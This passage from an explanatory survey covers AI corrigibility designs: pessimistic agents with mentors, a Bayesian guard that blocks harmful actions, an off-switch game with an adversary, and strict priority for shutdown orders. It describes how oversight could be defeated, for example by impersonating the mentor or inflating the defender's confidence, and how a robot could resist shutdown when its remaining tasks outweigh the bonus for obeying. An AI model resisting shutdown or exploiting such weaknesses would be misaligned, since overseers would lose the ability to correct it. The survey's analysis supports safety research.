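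Pessimism has this effect because some of the agent's models match everything seen so far but predict disaster after some new kind of event. Since the agent plans for the worst, it avoids the event or leaves the decision to its mentor.

The result holds despite a good deal of misplaced confidence, because updating by Bayes' rule rarely pushes the probability of a true hypothesis far below its starting value. If the truth is among the hypotheses and starts with probability w, the chance that its posterior ever falls below δw is at most δ. Suppose w is 1% and the designers accept a 5% risk of failure. The true model's probability then has at least a 95% chance of staying above 0.05% forever. As long as it does, a β of 99.95% keeps the true model in the agent's set, even if the agent is 99% sure of something false.

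Ruth's painted bowl shows why β has to be so high. The overconfident robot is 98% sure that she just wants it clean. At a β of 95%, the robot considers only that possibility and uses the dishwasher. At 99.95%, it also has to consider the 0.5% chance that she treasures the bowl, so it washes the bowl by hand.

None of this helps if the truth isn't among the hypotheses. The robot that considered only owners who keep 5% or 50% of their old food would stay wrong at any β, because Ruth kept 20%. If its designers had given a 20% owner a prior of 1% and split the rest evenly between the other two, the robot would have been more than 99.99% sure of the truth after 100 items. Cohen and Hutter meet the requirement by allowing a huge class of models, such as everything a computer could approximate, but then nobody can do the calculations. The true mentor must also be among the agent's models of mentors.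 An attacker who can trick or impersonate the mentor needs to do so only once, because one precedent for an event removes the protection against it.

### A bound on harm

The same fact about Bayes' rule can support a separate guard that checks another agent's actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose estimating how likely an action is to cause harm under cautious but plausible hypotheses, and rejecting the action if the risk is too high. In one simple form, the bound is

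P(harm | truth) ≤ max P(harm | h), over every hypothesis h with a posterior of at least δw

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis is always among those being compared, so this holds at every step.

Suppose a guard must block any action with more than a 1% chance of harm, and putting the bowl in the dishwasher does harm only if Ruth treasures it. A guard that averaged over the overconfident belief would put the risk at 0.5% and allow the action. With w at 1% and δ at 5%, the cautious guard considers every hypothesis with a posterior above 0.05%. That includes the hypothesis that Ruth treasures the bowl, under which harm is certain, so the guard blocks the action.

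The guard needs a definition of harm, uncorrupted data and a correctly computed posterior. It also needs a lower limit for w, which nobody can observe, much as the corruption-robust learners needed a cap on the number of false labels. If the limit is too high, the guard may exclude the true hypothesis. If it is very low, the guard blocks nearly every action, because almost every action is harmful under some hypothesis that is still included.

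### An opponent in the game

The designs so far have no adversary with its own aims. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) add one to the off-switch game in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*. Their motivating example is a program that defends a computer network and might damage important equipment while fighting off an intruder. The defender can make either of two moves, or ask a human who knows the payoffs and has seen the adversary's move. The human picks the better move for the defender with probability p.

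The defender asks if doing so is better than both of its own moves, given its beliefs about the payoffs, the adversary and p. For each move, what it expects to gain when she corrects it must exceed what it expects to lose when she wrongly overrules it. If the stakes are the same either way, and q is the defender's probability that a given move is the better one, the condition is simply

p > max(q, 1 − q)

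A defender that is 90% sure of its move asks a human only if she is right more than 90% of the time. As in the original off-switch game, it asks a perfectly reliable human whenever it has any real doubt, and never asks one who chooses at random.

This design relies on the defender's confidence. If an intruder raised that confidence from 90% to 99%, the defender would stop consulting a person who is right 95% of the time. It would also stop if the intruder convinced it that she was unreliable. The adversary in the paper tries neither attack, and it doesn't know what the defender believes or even that a human is advising it. The theorem therefore shows how the defender can stay correctable while fighting an adversary, but it doesn't cover attacks on the defender's beliefs.

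The defender's position looks fragile for two further reasons. Dable-Heath and colleagues expect the defender to ask fewer questions as the number of moves and opponents grows, because each answer then gives it less information. They also expect agents that keep learning from an imperfect supervisor to become certain enough to stop asking her.

### The case for keeping uncertainty

Confidence is easy to distort, but Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* against building a machine that doesn't use it. They repeat their earlier proof that deferring to an error-prone person is never the best choice for a machine that has no uncertainty about her utility. They add that the usual way of collecting preferences makes people look more error-prone than they are.

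Suppose a curry scores 9 for taste and 3 for health, and a soup scores 3 for taste and 9 for health. Ruth has no fixed exchange rate between taste and health. When she has to choose, she puts between 40% and 60% of the weight on taste, depending on the day, and picks the curry about half the time. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will infer that she chooses carelessly, even though she would never choose a dish that was worse for both taste and health.

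Benavoli and colleagues would let her say that she can't compare the two, and have the robot learn both scores. They proved that if she is rational, no other action is then better on every score than deferring. This doesn't guarantee that deferring is the best choice, because another action may still be better on some scores. The proof does show that some apparent human error comes from how designers ask the question.

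On shutdown, their conclusion is close to Nayebi's. Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 100 for obeying a shutdown order, and each task it completes is worth 1. If it had more than 100 tasks left, it would gain by ignoring the order, and any finite bonus fails if enough tasks remain. They therefore rank obedience strictly first and use the tasks only to break ties, which is what "non-Archimedean" means in their title. They also advise designers to build in this ranking instead of having the robot learn it. If the training data doesn't record whether people wanted a shutdown at the time, the robot will learn whichever preference was more common, and either resist shutdown or bring it about.

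The proof that uncertainty is necessary applies to machines that maximise the human's utility. It doesn't cover Nayebi's robot, for which waiting has a value of its own. The two positions therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. A strict ranking can make a machine stop even when it has no doubt about what people want, and uncertainty is still useful for choosing what to propose and which questions are worth someone's time. A strict ranking also suits some rules better than others. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing could never drive a car, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. An order to shut down is clearer, provided people have arranged for something safe to happen next, such as a pilot taking over from an autopilot.

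### What each design takes for granted

The table compares what each guarantee needs. An honest channel means that the feedback, orders and data come from the sources the machine assumes. A secure override is a way to stop or replace the machine's action, and an attacker can't disable it. Every design needs some form of honest channel, and several of the designs that rely least on the machine's confidence require more of the person.

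| Design | Correct prior | Correct human model | Honest channel | Reliable uncertainty on new inputs | Secure override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in the off-switch game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the switch must work |
| Obedient, cautious agent with a vigilant human | Not for the proof, but building one requires knowing her values | She must never miss a needed shutdown | Yes | No | Yes |
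| Ranked values | Not for waiting, but needed to predict impact | Not for waiting, but she must be vigilant to benefit | Yes, one forged approval may be enough | No, but the learned scores must be accurate on every input | Yes |
| Pessimistic agent with a mentor | The truth must be included, with enough weight for the chosen β | The true mentor must be included | Yes, for rewards and the mentor's actions | Requires exact Bayesian updating | The mentor must be able to act for it |
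| Bayesian bound on harm | The truth must be included, with a known minimum weight | Only as far as harm depends on what people want | Yes, for the data | Requires a correct posterior | The guard must be able to block actions |
| Network defender that can ask | Must leave real doubt about the best move | Yes, including how often she is right | Yes | Yes | Her answer must decide the move |
| Strict priority for shutdown orders | Not for shutdown, but needed for the tasks | Her order must be what she wants | Yes | Not for shutdown, but needed to defer on tasks | Yes |
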